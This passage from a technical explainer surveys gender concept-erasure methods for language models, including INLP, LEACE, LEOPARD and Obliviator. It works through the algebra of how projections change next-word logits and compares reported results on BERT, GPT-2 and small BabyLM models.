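| Word counts | 0.203 | 0.124 | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Summed word vectors | 0.184 | 0.089 | 78.1% | 73.0% |
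| BERT hidden states | 0.184 | 0.095 | 80.9% | 75.2% |

With BERT, the gap fell by about half and the classifier lost 5.7 percentage points of accuracy. The remaining errors also followed stereotypes less closely. The correlation between the classifier's advantage for women in a profession and the share of women in that profession fell from 0.883 before the projection to 0.470 after it.

A simpler approach is to delete pronouns and names from the text. With word vectors, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this left a correlation of 0.71, whereas INLP left 0.425 without changing the text. One reason is that biographies contain many subtler clues to gender. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict gender from biographies without explicit gender markers. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the full text.

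Later results for the same task vary. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) applied 100 rounds of INLP to multilingual BERT's representations of English biographies. Linear gender accuracy fell from 99.3% to 53.7%, the majority rate, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.1%. The paper averaged the hidden states over the whole biography, whereas the 2020 experiment used a single position and 300 rounds. Either difference could explain the smaller loss in profession accuracy.

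Iskander and colleagues got a less encouraging result with ordinary BERT, where INLP lowered profession accuracy by 4.2 points but reduced the gap only from 0.156 to 0.135. With RoBERTa, INLP reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.107 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The benefit thus depends on the model and on how the experimenter runs INLP, and the halved gap reported in 2020 is one result among several.

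INLP lowers accuracy more when the protected property is closely tied to the task. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this by classifying tweets as happy or sad. The protected property was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English, a rough stand-in for race. When both dialects were equally common in each mood, INLP lowered accuracy by one point. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell by 17 points, from 84% to 67%, while the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the original accuracy on the unbalanced data came from using dialect to predict mood.

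Removing linear gender signals may also leave the gender gap in a downstream task unchanged. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states from BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to predict whether answers on Stack Exchange, a group of Q&A websites, were helpful. They guessed users' genders from their display names. Instead of INLP, they tested SAL, a related linear method that deletes the directions that vary most with the label. On the site for computer users, the gender gap averaged 11.6 points both before and after the deletion. On the English-language site, it went from 9.9 to 9.8. As a control, deleting 50 random directions changed the gaps to 10.7 and 11.7, respectively.

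This experiment provides limited evidence, because the helpfulness classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. The same method did reduce the gaps for users' reputation and activity considerably. Still, a classifier's failure to find gender in the vectors does not guarantee equal treatment of men and women, so the two need to be measured separately.

### Subgroups and non-linear layers

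An invented example shows how guarded vectors can still reveal gender among the nurses alone. Each vector has two numbers, and the four groups are the same size.

| Group | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurses | 1 | −1 |
| Female surgeons | −1 | −1 |
| Male surgeons | −1 | 1 |

The average vector is (0, 0) for both women and men. By the condition on means, a linear classifier trained on all four groups with a standard loss gains nothing from either number, so INLP would find no direction to delete. (A line placed by hand could classify three of the four groups correctly, so the two definitions of guarding disagree here too.) Among the nurses alone, however, the second number predicts gender perfectly. It also does so among the surgeons, but with the sign reversed, so the two patterns cancel out in the full set.

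Training each round's classifier on a single profession solves this problem, because a classifier trained only on nurses would use the second number, and INLP would then delete that number for people in every profession.

In the same example, a neural network can recover gender after the projection. Adding the two numbers gives 2 for female nurses, −2 for female surgeons and 0 for all the men. A ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If one ReLU takes the sum and another takes the sum with its sign flipped, their outputs add up to 2 for every woman and 0 for every man, so a linear classifier placed after them can identify gender without error.

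Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for vectors that go straight into a linear layer, and they warn that it does not protect against non-linear classifiers. Jourdan and colleagues found that two-layer networks could still recover gender after LEACE and RLACE, so the problem isn't specific to INLP. Language models contain many non-linear layers, so if someone applies the projection in the middle of a model, later layers may rebuild a gender signal that no linear classifier could find at that point.

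Even a linear final layer can leak gender through its predictions, in the worst case completely, when it chooses among many answers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that, under certain assumptions, this cannot happen when there are only two possible answers, but the profession classifier has 28.

The protection also depends on the text used to train INLP. When Gonen and colleagues computed the projection from Spanish biographies and applied it to English ones, linear gender accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.1%. Yet a gender classifier trained on Spanish was about 97% accurate on English. Their explanation is that the languages largely share a few strong gender directions, but each also has its own. A classifier needs only some of these directions, while erasure has to remove all of them. A projection learned from biographies might similarly miss gender signals in other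 kinds of English text, though this experiment did not test that.

### Removing non-linear signals

Several newer methods try to stop non-linear classifiers, as well as linear ones, from predicting gender from the vectors. Iskander and colleagues proposed one called IGBP. In each round, they train a small neural network to predict gender, then shift every vector towards the network's boundary, where the network would give both genders equal probability. If the network is linear, this is the same as a round of INLP. On GloVe, the curved-boundary SVM's accuracy fell to 69.9% after IGBP, compared with 94.4% after INLP.

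Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, kept the orthogonal projection but changed how to find it. Their method, LEOPARD, does not delete the directions of classifiers. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training adjusts the projection until the vectors for men and women have distributions that are as similar as possible. To measure the difference between the distributions, they use a similarity function

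$$k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones, with $\sigma$ setting what counts as distant. They average it over pairs of women, over pairs of men, and over mixed pairs. The measure is

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{women}} + \bar{k}_{\text{men}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{mixed}}.$$

If the two distributions are the same, a woman's vector is on average as similar to men's vectors as to other women's, and $D$ is zero. For this choice of $k$, $D$ is zero only if the distributions match in every respect. LEACE only makes the means match. Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a form of LEACE first and then LEOPARD.

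On GloVe, the combined method kept 125 of the 300 dimensions, and a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 51.8%. The correlation with human ratings on a similarity test fell from 0.70 to 0.64, so the vectors kept most of their meaning. In 2020, INLP had kept at least 195 dimensions, and a neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy.

The projection reduced task accuracy more for biographies. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 55.9%, close to the majority rate of 53.5%, but profession accuracy had fallen from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, gender accuracy fell by less than two more points, while profession accuracy fell to 54.1%.

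Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much profession accuracy is lost as gender information is removed. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to make the vectors gradually less dependent on gender while preserving other information. After each step, they trained several non-linear classifiers to predict gender and recorded the highest accuracy. On unmodified BERT vectors, the best of the older methods they tested, which included INLP, left gender accuracy about 8 points above chance. Obliviator reduced it to chance, but profession accuracy clearly fell.

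A later method, from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), reduces the loss. It trains one network, the encoder, to turn each hidden state into a new vector, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the hidden state from that vector and the person's gender label. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, the new vector doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes the encoder for including it. The vector has to keep everything else for the decoder to rebuild the hidden state.

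The table compares results for biographies encoded with BERT. The gender figures come from non-linear classifiers, which differ between the papers, so small differences in these figures mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| INLP | 95.8% | 75.7% | Iskander and colleagues |
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% | Iskander and colleagues |
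| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, using profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

INLP did poorly in this comparison. It lowered accuracy at predicting profession by about four points, yet a neural network could still identify gender almost every time.

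When gender and profession are correlated, a projection cannot remove all information about gender without losing some about profession. If nine in ten nurses in a collection are women, guessing that a nurse is a woman will be right 90% of the time. Jourdan and colleagues therefore compare their results with the accuracy of guessing gender from profession alone, and consider it pointless to go below that level. For their theoretical guarantees, Simai and colleagues assume that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, which they acknowledge is an idealisation.

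But the correlation in the data does not explain all of the loss. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on the same biographies with hidden states from two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B, and lost less profession accuracy than with BERT. When Obliviator had access to the profession labels, fully erasing gender from DeepSeek's hidden states caused only a mild loss. Since the biographies were the same in each case, much of the loss must come from how a given model mixes gender with other information in its hidden states.

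Not all of these methods are suitable for a model that generates text. The encoders in Obliviator and in Simai and colleagues' method produce vectors in a new format that is incompatible with a language model's output vectors. For text generation, Simai and colleagues use the decoder to shift hidden states from one value of a property to another, which is a different goal from erasing the property. LEOPARD produces an ordinary projection matrix, which could replace INLP's in a language model. But the matrix that brought gender prediction close to chance in BERT removed 618 of the 768 dimensions.

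## How projecting a hidden state changes the next word

In the biography experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the final layer on the projected vectors so that it could adapt to the missing directions. In text generation, the output vectors usually stay unchanged. The experimenter multiplies the last hidden state by $P$, and the model uses the projected state to score its vocabulary. Liang, Wu and colleagues applied INLP to GPT-2 this way in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021), and Mahesh did the same with Llama 3.1 8B.

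The projection's effect on each word's logit can be worked out with algebra alone. The examples use invented numbers, so they illustrate what can happen in a model but don't show how large the effects are in a real one.

### The change in a word's logit

The projection changes a word's logit from $u \cdot h$ to $u \cdot Ph$, where $u$ is the word's output vector and $h$ is the hidden state. The matrix $P$ is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ equals the entry in row $j$ and column $i$. A symmetric matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other:

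$$u \cdot (Ph) = (Pu) \cdot h$$

Projecting the hidden state has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and projecting the output vector of every word in the vocabulary. The edit therefore applies to words like "nurturing", "employed" and "Tuesday", even if INLP learned its directions from only a few dozen pairs such as "king" and "queen".

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a similar equivalence in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*. Their method changes a model's style by multiplying its output vectors by a learned matrix, but their program transforms the hidden state instead. This is faster, and it leaves the stored vectors unchanged. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, so editing them would also change how those models process input words.

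Let $Q = I - P$, the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the removed subspace. The projection then changes the logit by $-u \cdot Qh$. If INLP has removed a single direction $w$, this becomes

$$\text{change in logit} = -(u \cdot w)(h \cdot w).$$

Projecting out a gender direction subtracts the product of two numbers from a word's logit. The first is the component of the word's output embedding along that direction, and the second is the component of the context's hidden state along it. If either is zero, the logit stays the same. If they have the same sign, the logit falls, and if they have opposite signs, it rises.

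### An example with three words

Suppose that the hidden state $h = (2, 1, 3)$ from the earlier example belongs to the context "The nurse was" and that positive values along that example's direction, $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, indicate female gender. As before, $h \cdot w$ is 2 and the projection changes $h$ to $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. The vocabulary has only three words.

| Word | Output vector | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
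|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurturing | (1, 1, 0.5) | 4.5 | 1.7 | 47% | 3% |
| employed | (0, 0, 1.4) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 35% | 41% |
| assertive | (−0.3, −0.4, 1.5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 17% | 56% |

"Nurturing" has a component of 1.4 along $w$, so its logit falls by 1.4 × 2 = 2.8. "Assertive" has a component of −0.5, so its logit rises by 1. "Employed" has no component along $w$, so its logit doesn't change, but its probability still rises because the softmax now divides by a smaller total.

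Suppose the hidden state for "The mechanic was" differs from the nurse's only in its component along $w$, which is −2, so the state is $(-0.4, -2.2, 3)$. Before the projection, "assertive" has a probability of 79% in this context and "nurturing" has 0.1%. The projection adds $2w$, which gives $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$, the same result as for the nurse, so the three probabilities are again 3%, 41% and 56%.

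The purpose of the edit is to make the two contexts equal. Liang and colleagues call a model locally biased if swapping a gendered word in the context, such as "he" for "she", changes the next word's probabilities. The projection removes this bias completely when the two hidden states differ only inside the removed subspace.

Another goal is to keep the model's legitimate associations. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", the model should lose the stereotyped link between "man" and "doctor" but keep the link between "surgery" and "doctor", which is ordinary knowledge. The projection preserves the link with "surgery" only to the extent that it lies outside the removed subspace.

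The pronouns "she" and "he" also get equal logits in every context if their output vectors differ only inside the removed subspace. This includes contexts such as "The woman said that", where "she" should be more likely.

The formula assumes that the model takes the dot products directly after the projection. In GPT-2, the last layer's vector first goes through a normalisation step, which rescales it and adds a constant vector, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. If the projection comes before that step, it can also change the logits of words with no gender component, such as "employed". Removing $2w$ shortens $h$ from $\sqrt{14}$ to $\sqrt{10}$, and a normaliser that restored the old length would multiply what remains by about 1.18, raising the logit of "employed" from 4.2 to about 5.

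### When both kinds of trait word become rare

In the nurse's context, the projection made "nurturing" less likely and "assertive" more likely. In the mechanic's context, it did the reverse. Removing any single direction that has communal words on one side and agentic words on the other cannot lower the logits of both in the same context. Yet in Mahesh's experiment, both kinds of trait word were rare after the projection. If the projection caused that, removing one pure gender direction does not obviously explain it.

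However, a word's probability can fall even when its logit rises. In the nurse's context, the logit of "assertive" rose by one, which multiplies the word's weight in the softmax by 2.7. In a full vocabulary, its probability would still fall if the total weight of all the words grew by a larger factor, for instance because many other words on the male side gained too.

Removing stereotypes can also make trait words less likely on average across contexts. For the nurse and the mechanic, the projection lowered the average combined probability of the two trait words from 72% to 59%, because it removed the boost each word had been getting in the context that matched its stereotype. If a model used trait words almost entirely because of such boosts, an edit that removed only gender could make both kinds rare, which would be a successful removal of stereotypes rather than over-correction.

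INLP also removes more than one direction. Mahesh's runs took 23 to 26 rounds. With several orthogonal directions, the changes add up:

$$\text{change in logit} = -\sum_i (u \cdot w_i)(h \cdot w_i)$$

The two kinds of trait word may be on opposite sides of $w_1$ but on the same side of a later direction, such as the second direction from the earlier example, $w_2 = (0.48, -0.36, 0.8)$. Deleting $w_2$ as well lowers "nurturing" from 1.7 to 0.14 and "assertive" from 4.5 to 0.9.

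That drop alone doesn't make trait words rare, because the logit for "employed" also falls, from 4.2 to 0.84, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. They are now 19% for "nurturing", 39% for "employed" and 42% for "assertive", closer to an even split than before. If the loop continued until the hidden state was zero, all the logits would be zero and every word would be equally likely.

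Removing the later directions would lower the probability of trait words relative to neutral ones only if those directions encoded something that "nurturing" and "assertive" share and "employed" lacks, such as describing someone's character.

### Deleting the average along with the gender

A linear classifier's threshold does not have to be zero. Suppose hidden states score 2 along $w$ in female contexts and 1 in male contexts, with an average of 1.5. The gender information is in whether a state scores half a point above or below the average, but a plain projection also deletes the 1.5 that all the contexts share.

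Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state. The change in a word's logit then splits into two parts:

$$-u \cdot Qh = -u \cdot Q\mu \;-\; u \cdot Q(h - \mu)$$

The first part is the same in every context. The second depends on how the context differs from the average, and it contains the gender signal. Han and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector to the hidden state gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty, which they compare to a soft blacklist. By the same reasoning, a plain projection can penalise "nurturing" by a constant amount whether the text is about a nurse, a mechanic or a bridge.

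The remedy is to subtract the average before the projection and add it back afterwards:

$$h' = P(h - \mu) + \mu$$

The table shows the logits of the three words when the female context is $h = (2, 1, 3)$ and the male context is the same vector minus $w$. After either edit, the two contexts have the same logits.

| Word | Female context | Male context | After plain projection | After projection that keeps the mean |
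|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurturing | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| employed | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| assertive | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

When the edit keeps the mean, each logit ends up halfway between its values in the two contexts, as one would expect from removing gender. The plain projection lowers the logit for "nurturing" below both of its original values, though removing gender should have raised it in the male context. The resulting probabilities of "nurturing", "employed" and "assertive" are 29%, 43% and 28% when the edit keeps the mean, and 3%, 41% and 56% with the plain projection.

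*LEACE* proves that adding a constant to the projected vectors does not affect whether they are linearly guarded, so an edit can keep the mean, as the LEACE edit does, and still guard the property. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about the direction that joins the class means. Deleting that direction with a plain projection is the smallest edit that guards the property if the hidden states average zero, have the same spread in every dimension and have no correlations between dimensions. Real hidden states need not satisfy any of these conditions.

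The problem matters less for the biography classifiers, because a retrained final layer can usually learn a new constant for each profession to make up for the missing average. A language model with fixed output vectors cannot make this correction. Mahesh describes applying a projection matrix to the final hidden states but does not mention restoring the mean, so the fixed shift may have contributed to the results. With one pure gender direction, the shift moves the two trait words in the table in opposite directions, so it would not explain a fall in both. But the shifts from two dozen directions could add up to a penalty for both words.

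The practical effect of the average hidden state depends on its size in the removed subspace. None of the following studies measured that size for gender, but they suggest that the average is sizeable overall. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) describes hidden states as concentrated in a narrow cone and subtracts their mean before comparing words, because shared directions can otherwise dominate the similarity scores.

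*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared hidden states from different prompts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The average was about 0.2 for a Llama model and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for Pythia. For vectors scaled to length one, the average cosine roughly equals the squared length of their mean, so the mean vector, which is the part they share, makes up about a fifth of the squared length in Llama and four fifths in Pythia. The measurements exclude the last layer, where Mahesh applied the projection.

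Kobayashi and colleagues removed the constant vector that GPT-2 adds just before it computes the logits. This moved probability from common words to rare ones, because the constant had encoded how often each word occurs. Perplexity on human-written text rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest GPT-2, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest. They deleted the whole constant, whereas INLP would delete only the part inside the removed subspace. Still, the experiment confirms that a change that doesn't depend on the context can alter a model's word choice, at least in small models.

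*LEACE* reports a related experiment that erased part-of-speech information, rather than gender, at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an older Meta model. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the LEACE method, and to 3.24 with SAL, which does not restore the mean. Predicting words from their overall frequencies, without context, would have given a loss of 2.90. SAL also ignores correlations between dimensions, so the missing mean may account for only part of the difference between the two methods.

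### What an edit at the last layer leaves alone

At each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text by reading vectors, called keys and values, that the same layer computed for those positions. A projection at the last layer happens after attention has run at every layer, so the keys, the values and the hidden states of all earlier layers still contain whatever gender information they had.

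The projection changes only the last hidden state, so the model processes "nurse" and "she" in the prompt "The nurse said that she" just as it would without the edit. The projection must be repeated for each new word. Any gender signal in the last hidden state that lies outside the removed subspace still affects the logits.

Editing an earlier layer instead could let later layers rebuild the signal. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives an example from outside language. The experimenters used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from the output of one layer. A linear predictor explained about 90% of the variation in that measure before the edit and none afterwards. After the next attention step, the measure was again nearly as easy to predict as without the edit.

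At the last layer, no later attention step can rebuild the signal in this way. Repeating INLP at many layers is not a practical alternative because the damage accumulates. *LEACE* warns that doing this turns a model's output into gibberish.

The last-layer edit can influence later hidden states only by changing which words the model chooses. For example, if the projection changes "nurturing" to "employed", the model continues the sentence from "employed". The projection does not remove words already in the text, so a "she" from the prompt or from the model's own output remains fully available to the model at every later position.

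Liang and colleagues observed such an effect in GPT-2. After they had corrected the first word in a text that was sensitive to bias, the remaining text was significantly less biased even without further edits. (They also tested a version that blends the edited and the original predictions.)

The same dependence may affect counts of trait words. "The nurse was nurturing" can easily continue with "and supportive", while "The nurse was employed" is more likely to continue with "at a hospital". A small change in the probabilities for the word after "was" could therefore remove several trait words from the sentence, even if the projection had little direct effect on the later ones.

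## Effects on text from GPT-2 and later models

When Liang and colleagues applied INLP at full strength to the smallest GPT-2 model, its next-word predictions became fairer but less accurate. They therefore developed autoregressive INLP, which mixes the edited predictions with the original ones. "Autoregressive" means generating text word by word.

### Blending edited and original predictions

A model partway through a sentence has processed only its beginning, so the INLP classifiers have to recognise gender in unfinished sentences. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on short templates such as "The woman was known for", on sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and film reviews, and on fragments of those sentences.

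A classifier trained only on the templates was right 91.4% of the time on templates but only 53.6% on real sentences. Training on all of the material raised accuracy on real sentences to 63.7%. INLP can remove only the signals that its classifiers find, so a projection learned from templates alone would probably have missed much of the gender information in ordinary text.

Iterative nullspace projection ran for 80 rounds with three classes, until a new classifier did no better than chance, at about 33% accuracy. Each round removed up to three directions, so the procedure could have removed up to 240 of the 768 dimensions.

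For each new word, the program computes the model's original probabilities, $p^*$, and the probabilities after the projection, $\hat{p}$. It then takes a weighted average:

$$p(w) = \alpha\,\hat{p}(w) + (1 - \alpha)\,p^*(w)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, and $\alpha = 1$ applies the projection in full. In the earlier three-word example, the full projection lowered the probability of "nurturing" in the nurse's context from 47% to 3%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would fall only to 25%. In a given context, every word keeps at least $1 - \alpha$ of its original probability, so $\alpha = 0.5$ can at most halve a word's probability, while a full projection can bring it close to zero.

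The user can fix $\alpha$ in advance or let the program set it separately for each word. For the second option, Liang and colleagues first made a list of bias-sensitive words. They found the main gender directions in GloVe's word vectors from ten pairs such as "he" and "she", then picked the words with the largest components along those directions. "Captain" and "football" came out as male, "midwife" and "socialite" as female. (None of Mahesh's twenty trait words is among the 100 most male-leaning or the 100 most female-leaning words they list.) The weight is then

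$$\alpha_t = \frac{\sum_{w \in V'} p^*(w)\,q(w)}{\sum_{w \in V'} p^*(w)},$$

where $V'$ contains the bias-sensitive words among the model's most likely next words, and $q(w)$ measures how strongly gendered a word is. If "midwife" has a probability of 2% and a $q$ of 0.9, and "captain" has a probability of 6% and a $q$ of 0.5, then $\alpha_t$ is (0.018 + 0.030) / 0.08 = 0.6.

The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on how strongly gendered the sensitive candidates are and hardly at all on how many there are, because the formula divides by the total probability of the sensitive words. It therefore doesn't quite meet the stated aim of editing more when many of the likely next words are sensitive. If "midwife" were the only sensitive candidate, $\alpha_t$ would be 0.9, although the model would pick some other word 98% of the time.

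### What fairness costs in GPT-2

Liang and colleagues measured bias by how much swapping gendered words changed the next-word probabilities, and quality by how much probability the model gave to the actual next word in the original text. Raising $\alpha$ gradually moved the results from those of the unedited model, which predicted best and was the most biased, to those of full INLP, which was the fairest but predicted less well. In many of their charts, the first gains in fairness worsened prediction only slightly, but the losses grew as $\alpha$ approached 1.

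They also compared whole sentences using a regard classifier, which labels a text as presenting a person positively, neutrally or negatively. The table shows the differences between completions about men and those about women, for prompts about respect and prompts about occupation.

| Regard | Respect, unedited GPT-2 | Respect, autoregressive INLP | Occupation, unedited GPT-2 | Occupation, autoregressive INLP |
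|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Neutral | 0.134 | 0.000 | 0.088 | 0.046 |
| Negative | 0.160 | 0.003 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

The gender differences almost disappeared for respect and roughly halved for occupation, except for a positive gap that was already tiny and grew slightly. This is good evidence that the model wrote about men and women more similarly. It is only weak evidence against over-correction, because a model that had stopped describing anyone's character would also have small gaps.

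The experimenters found a reason for the loss of quality through an ablation, in which they varied parts of the method one at a time. A well-trained bias classifier also picks up much information about the context, which the projection then deletes along with gender. Kumar and colleagues had predicted this mixing in theory. The user must therefore choose between a weak classifier that misses gender signals and a strong one that uses whatever goes with gender in the training text, which may include the topic of the sentence.

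When Liang and colleagues searched for gendered words with GPT-2's own vectors instead of GloVe's, the most male-leaning words included "the", "in", "of" and "and", which they deleted from their list. This suggests that the damage could reach very common words. A projection doesn't exclude any words, so it changes the logits of these if its directions overlap with the one they found.

### When a worse model looks less biased

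Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared INLP with four other methods on the smallest GPT-2 and three models of the BERT family. They trained INLP on three classes of Wikipedia sentences, those with a male word, a female word or no gendered word. They used 80 classifiers for the BERT-family models but only 10 for GPT-2, where using more proved unstable.

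The main test was StereoSet, in which a model ranks three ways to fill a gap. For "Our housekeeper is ___", the stereotyped option is "Mexican", the anti-stereotyped one is "American" and the meaningless one is "computer". The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model ranks the stereotyped option above the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one.

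The table gives the results for gender, along with perplexity on Wikipedia text. SentenceDebias extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues from words to sentences. Self-Debias prompts the model to write discriminatory text, identifies the words this makes more likely, and lowers their probability in the actual output.

| GPT-2 version | Perplexity | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
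|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.2 | 62.65 | 91.01 |
| INLP | 42.5 | 60.17 | 91.62 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 56.05 | 87.43 |
| Self-Debias | 31.9 | 60.84 | 89.07 |

INLP lowered the stereotype score on StereoSet by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the way to 50, and lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.87 to 53.44. The rise in perplexity means that the edited model gave the actual next word about 29% less probability, as a geometric average. Self-Debias achieved most of INLP's reduction on StereoSet with hardly any rise in perplexity, but it lowered the CrowS-Pairs score less.

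INLP made perplexity worse but slightly improved the language modelling score. Both can happen because the score measures only whether the model gives a sensible word a higher probability than an absurd one. A model can do this and still spread its probability poorly over tens of thousands of other words, which worsens perplexity. Perplexity is therefore the better indicator of damage to ordinary text.

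Meade and colleagues warn that a lower stereotype score may just mean a worse model. A model that chose at random between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options would score a perfect 50 but be useless for writing. They also note that these tests can detect bias in a model but can't rule it out.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, tested INLP on four sizes of GPT-2, using the StereoSet examples that involve both gender and occupation. The smallest model gave an extreme result. Its stereotype score improved from 55.8 to 52, which on its own would suggest that the model was nearly free of bias. But its language modelling score fell from 89.5 to 41.0, meaning that the edited model preferred a meaningless word to a meaningful one more often than not.

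The perplexities tell a similar story:

| GPT-2 size | Unedited | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.2 | about 67,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Medium | 18.5 | about 1,700,000,000,000,000 |
| Large | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| Extra-large | 14.8 | 17.7 |

A model that gave all 50,257 vocabulary entries the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. The two smaller models did far worse, so they must have put nearly all their probability on wrong words. This is hard to reconcile with the perplexity of 42.5 that Meade and colleagues measured for the small model. The number of classifiers may partly explain the difference, given the instability they had noticed. However, SentenceDebias also failed in the small model, with a perplexity of about 270 billion against 65.5 in the earlier survey. The problem may therefore lie in how Liu and colleagues set up the edits on the smaller models, and the INLP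 results for those two models are weak evidence against the method.

The results for the larger models are more believable. Perplexity rose by 28% in one and 20% in the other, less than the 41% in the earlier survey. The projection may harm larger models less, as removing GPT-2's constant vector did. But the stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal, improved only in the extra-large model, from 55.1 to 53.2. In the large model it worsened from 52.1 to 55.3.

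### Results for religion and race

The StereoSet results in the paper on autoregressive INLP concern religion, so they do not directly support its use for gender, but they help to show the effect of blending. Full INLP lowered GPT-2's language modelling score from 88.46 to 82.83 and its stereotype score from 58.02 to 55.91. The blended version did better on both, with scores of 89.13 and 54.57.

Liang and colleagues also tried a projection trained for 15 epochs instead of 30. Full INLP with this projection had a language modelling score of 86.64 and a stereotype score of 50.16. The 30-epoch projection had therefore damaged the model more and left more measured bias.

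The human ratings also concern religion. Five annotators rated the generated sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores barely differed between GPT-2 and autoregressive INLP, with fairness rising from 3.93 to 4.00 and clarity falling from 4.97 to 4.93.

Meade and colleagues found no such benefit for religion or race. With INLP, GPT-2's stereotype score for religion rose from 63.26 to 63.95, and its score for race stayed at about 58.9. The ten classifiers they used may have been too few. Gender may also be easier to remove than religion or race, because English marks it so often with words such as "he" and "she".

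### Small models and the timing of the edit

van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, applied INLP to a model's input word vectors, at the opposite end from the last hidden state. They trained a small model of an older type, an LSTM, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. This let them watch gender take shape during training. Over time, one of the numbers in each word vector came to hold most of the gender information. A classifier that used only this number could tell male from female words about 90% of the time, compared with about 93% for one that used the whole vector.

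The bias measure compares sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. If the model's hidden state for the janitor is closer to the one for the man, the word leans male. Three rounds of INLP greatly reduced this bias in the fully trained model, with very little rise in perplexity. From the fourth round onwards, the model predicted text less well.

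The same procedure worked much less well on a copy of the model saved early in training, when gender was still spread over many dimensions. INLP can remove a property with little loss of other information if the model stores it in a few directions that it uses for little else. If the property is spread out, each round removes more unrelated information.

The rounds affected the two genders unequally. In the word vectors, the first round greatly reduced the female lean of words such as "nurse" but slightly increased the average male lean of words such as "engineer". The dominant number mainly separated female words from the rest, and male associations were spread across the other numbers. In the sentence comparisons, the male lean fell more at first, a reversal that van der Wal and colleagues could not explain. Both fell only after more than two rounds. Stopping early could leave a new imbalance,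 so anyone who counts agentic and communal words after an edit needs to count them separately.

Liu and colleagues used an even narrower method, changing only the input vectors of occupation words. They adjusted each vector until the model assigned "he" and "she" about equal probability in neutral sentences about that occupation. Perplexity rose by about 1% in the extra-large GPT-2 and 4% in the small one, but it doubled in the medium one. Editing few words usually does little harm to the rest of the vocabulary, but it doesn't remove any bias in the later layers.

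A more recent test used BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard or read by age 13. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), models that performed better tended to be more biased. The correlation between performance and bias was 0.83 among nine BabyLMs and 0.75 among sixteen standard models. This strengthens the warning about worse models, because almost any damage to a model might lower its bias score.

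Trhlik and colleagues then applied INLP for gender to BERT and two BabyLMs, and it lowered the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores in all three. On tests of grammar and basic world knowledge, the effects varied:

- A BabyLM that had gone through its training text 1,500 times improved. The projection may have removed details that the model had memorised from that text.
- A BabyLM with only 20 passes through the text lost useful information.
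- BERT suffered no severe loss.

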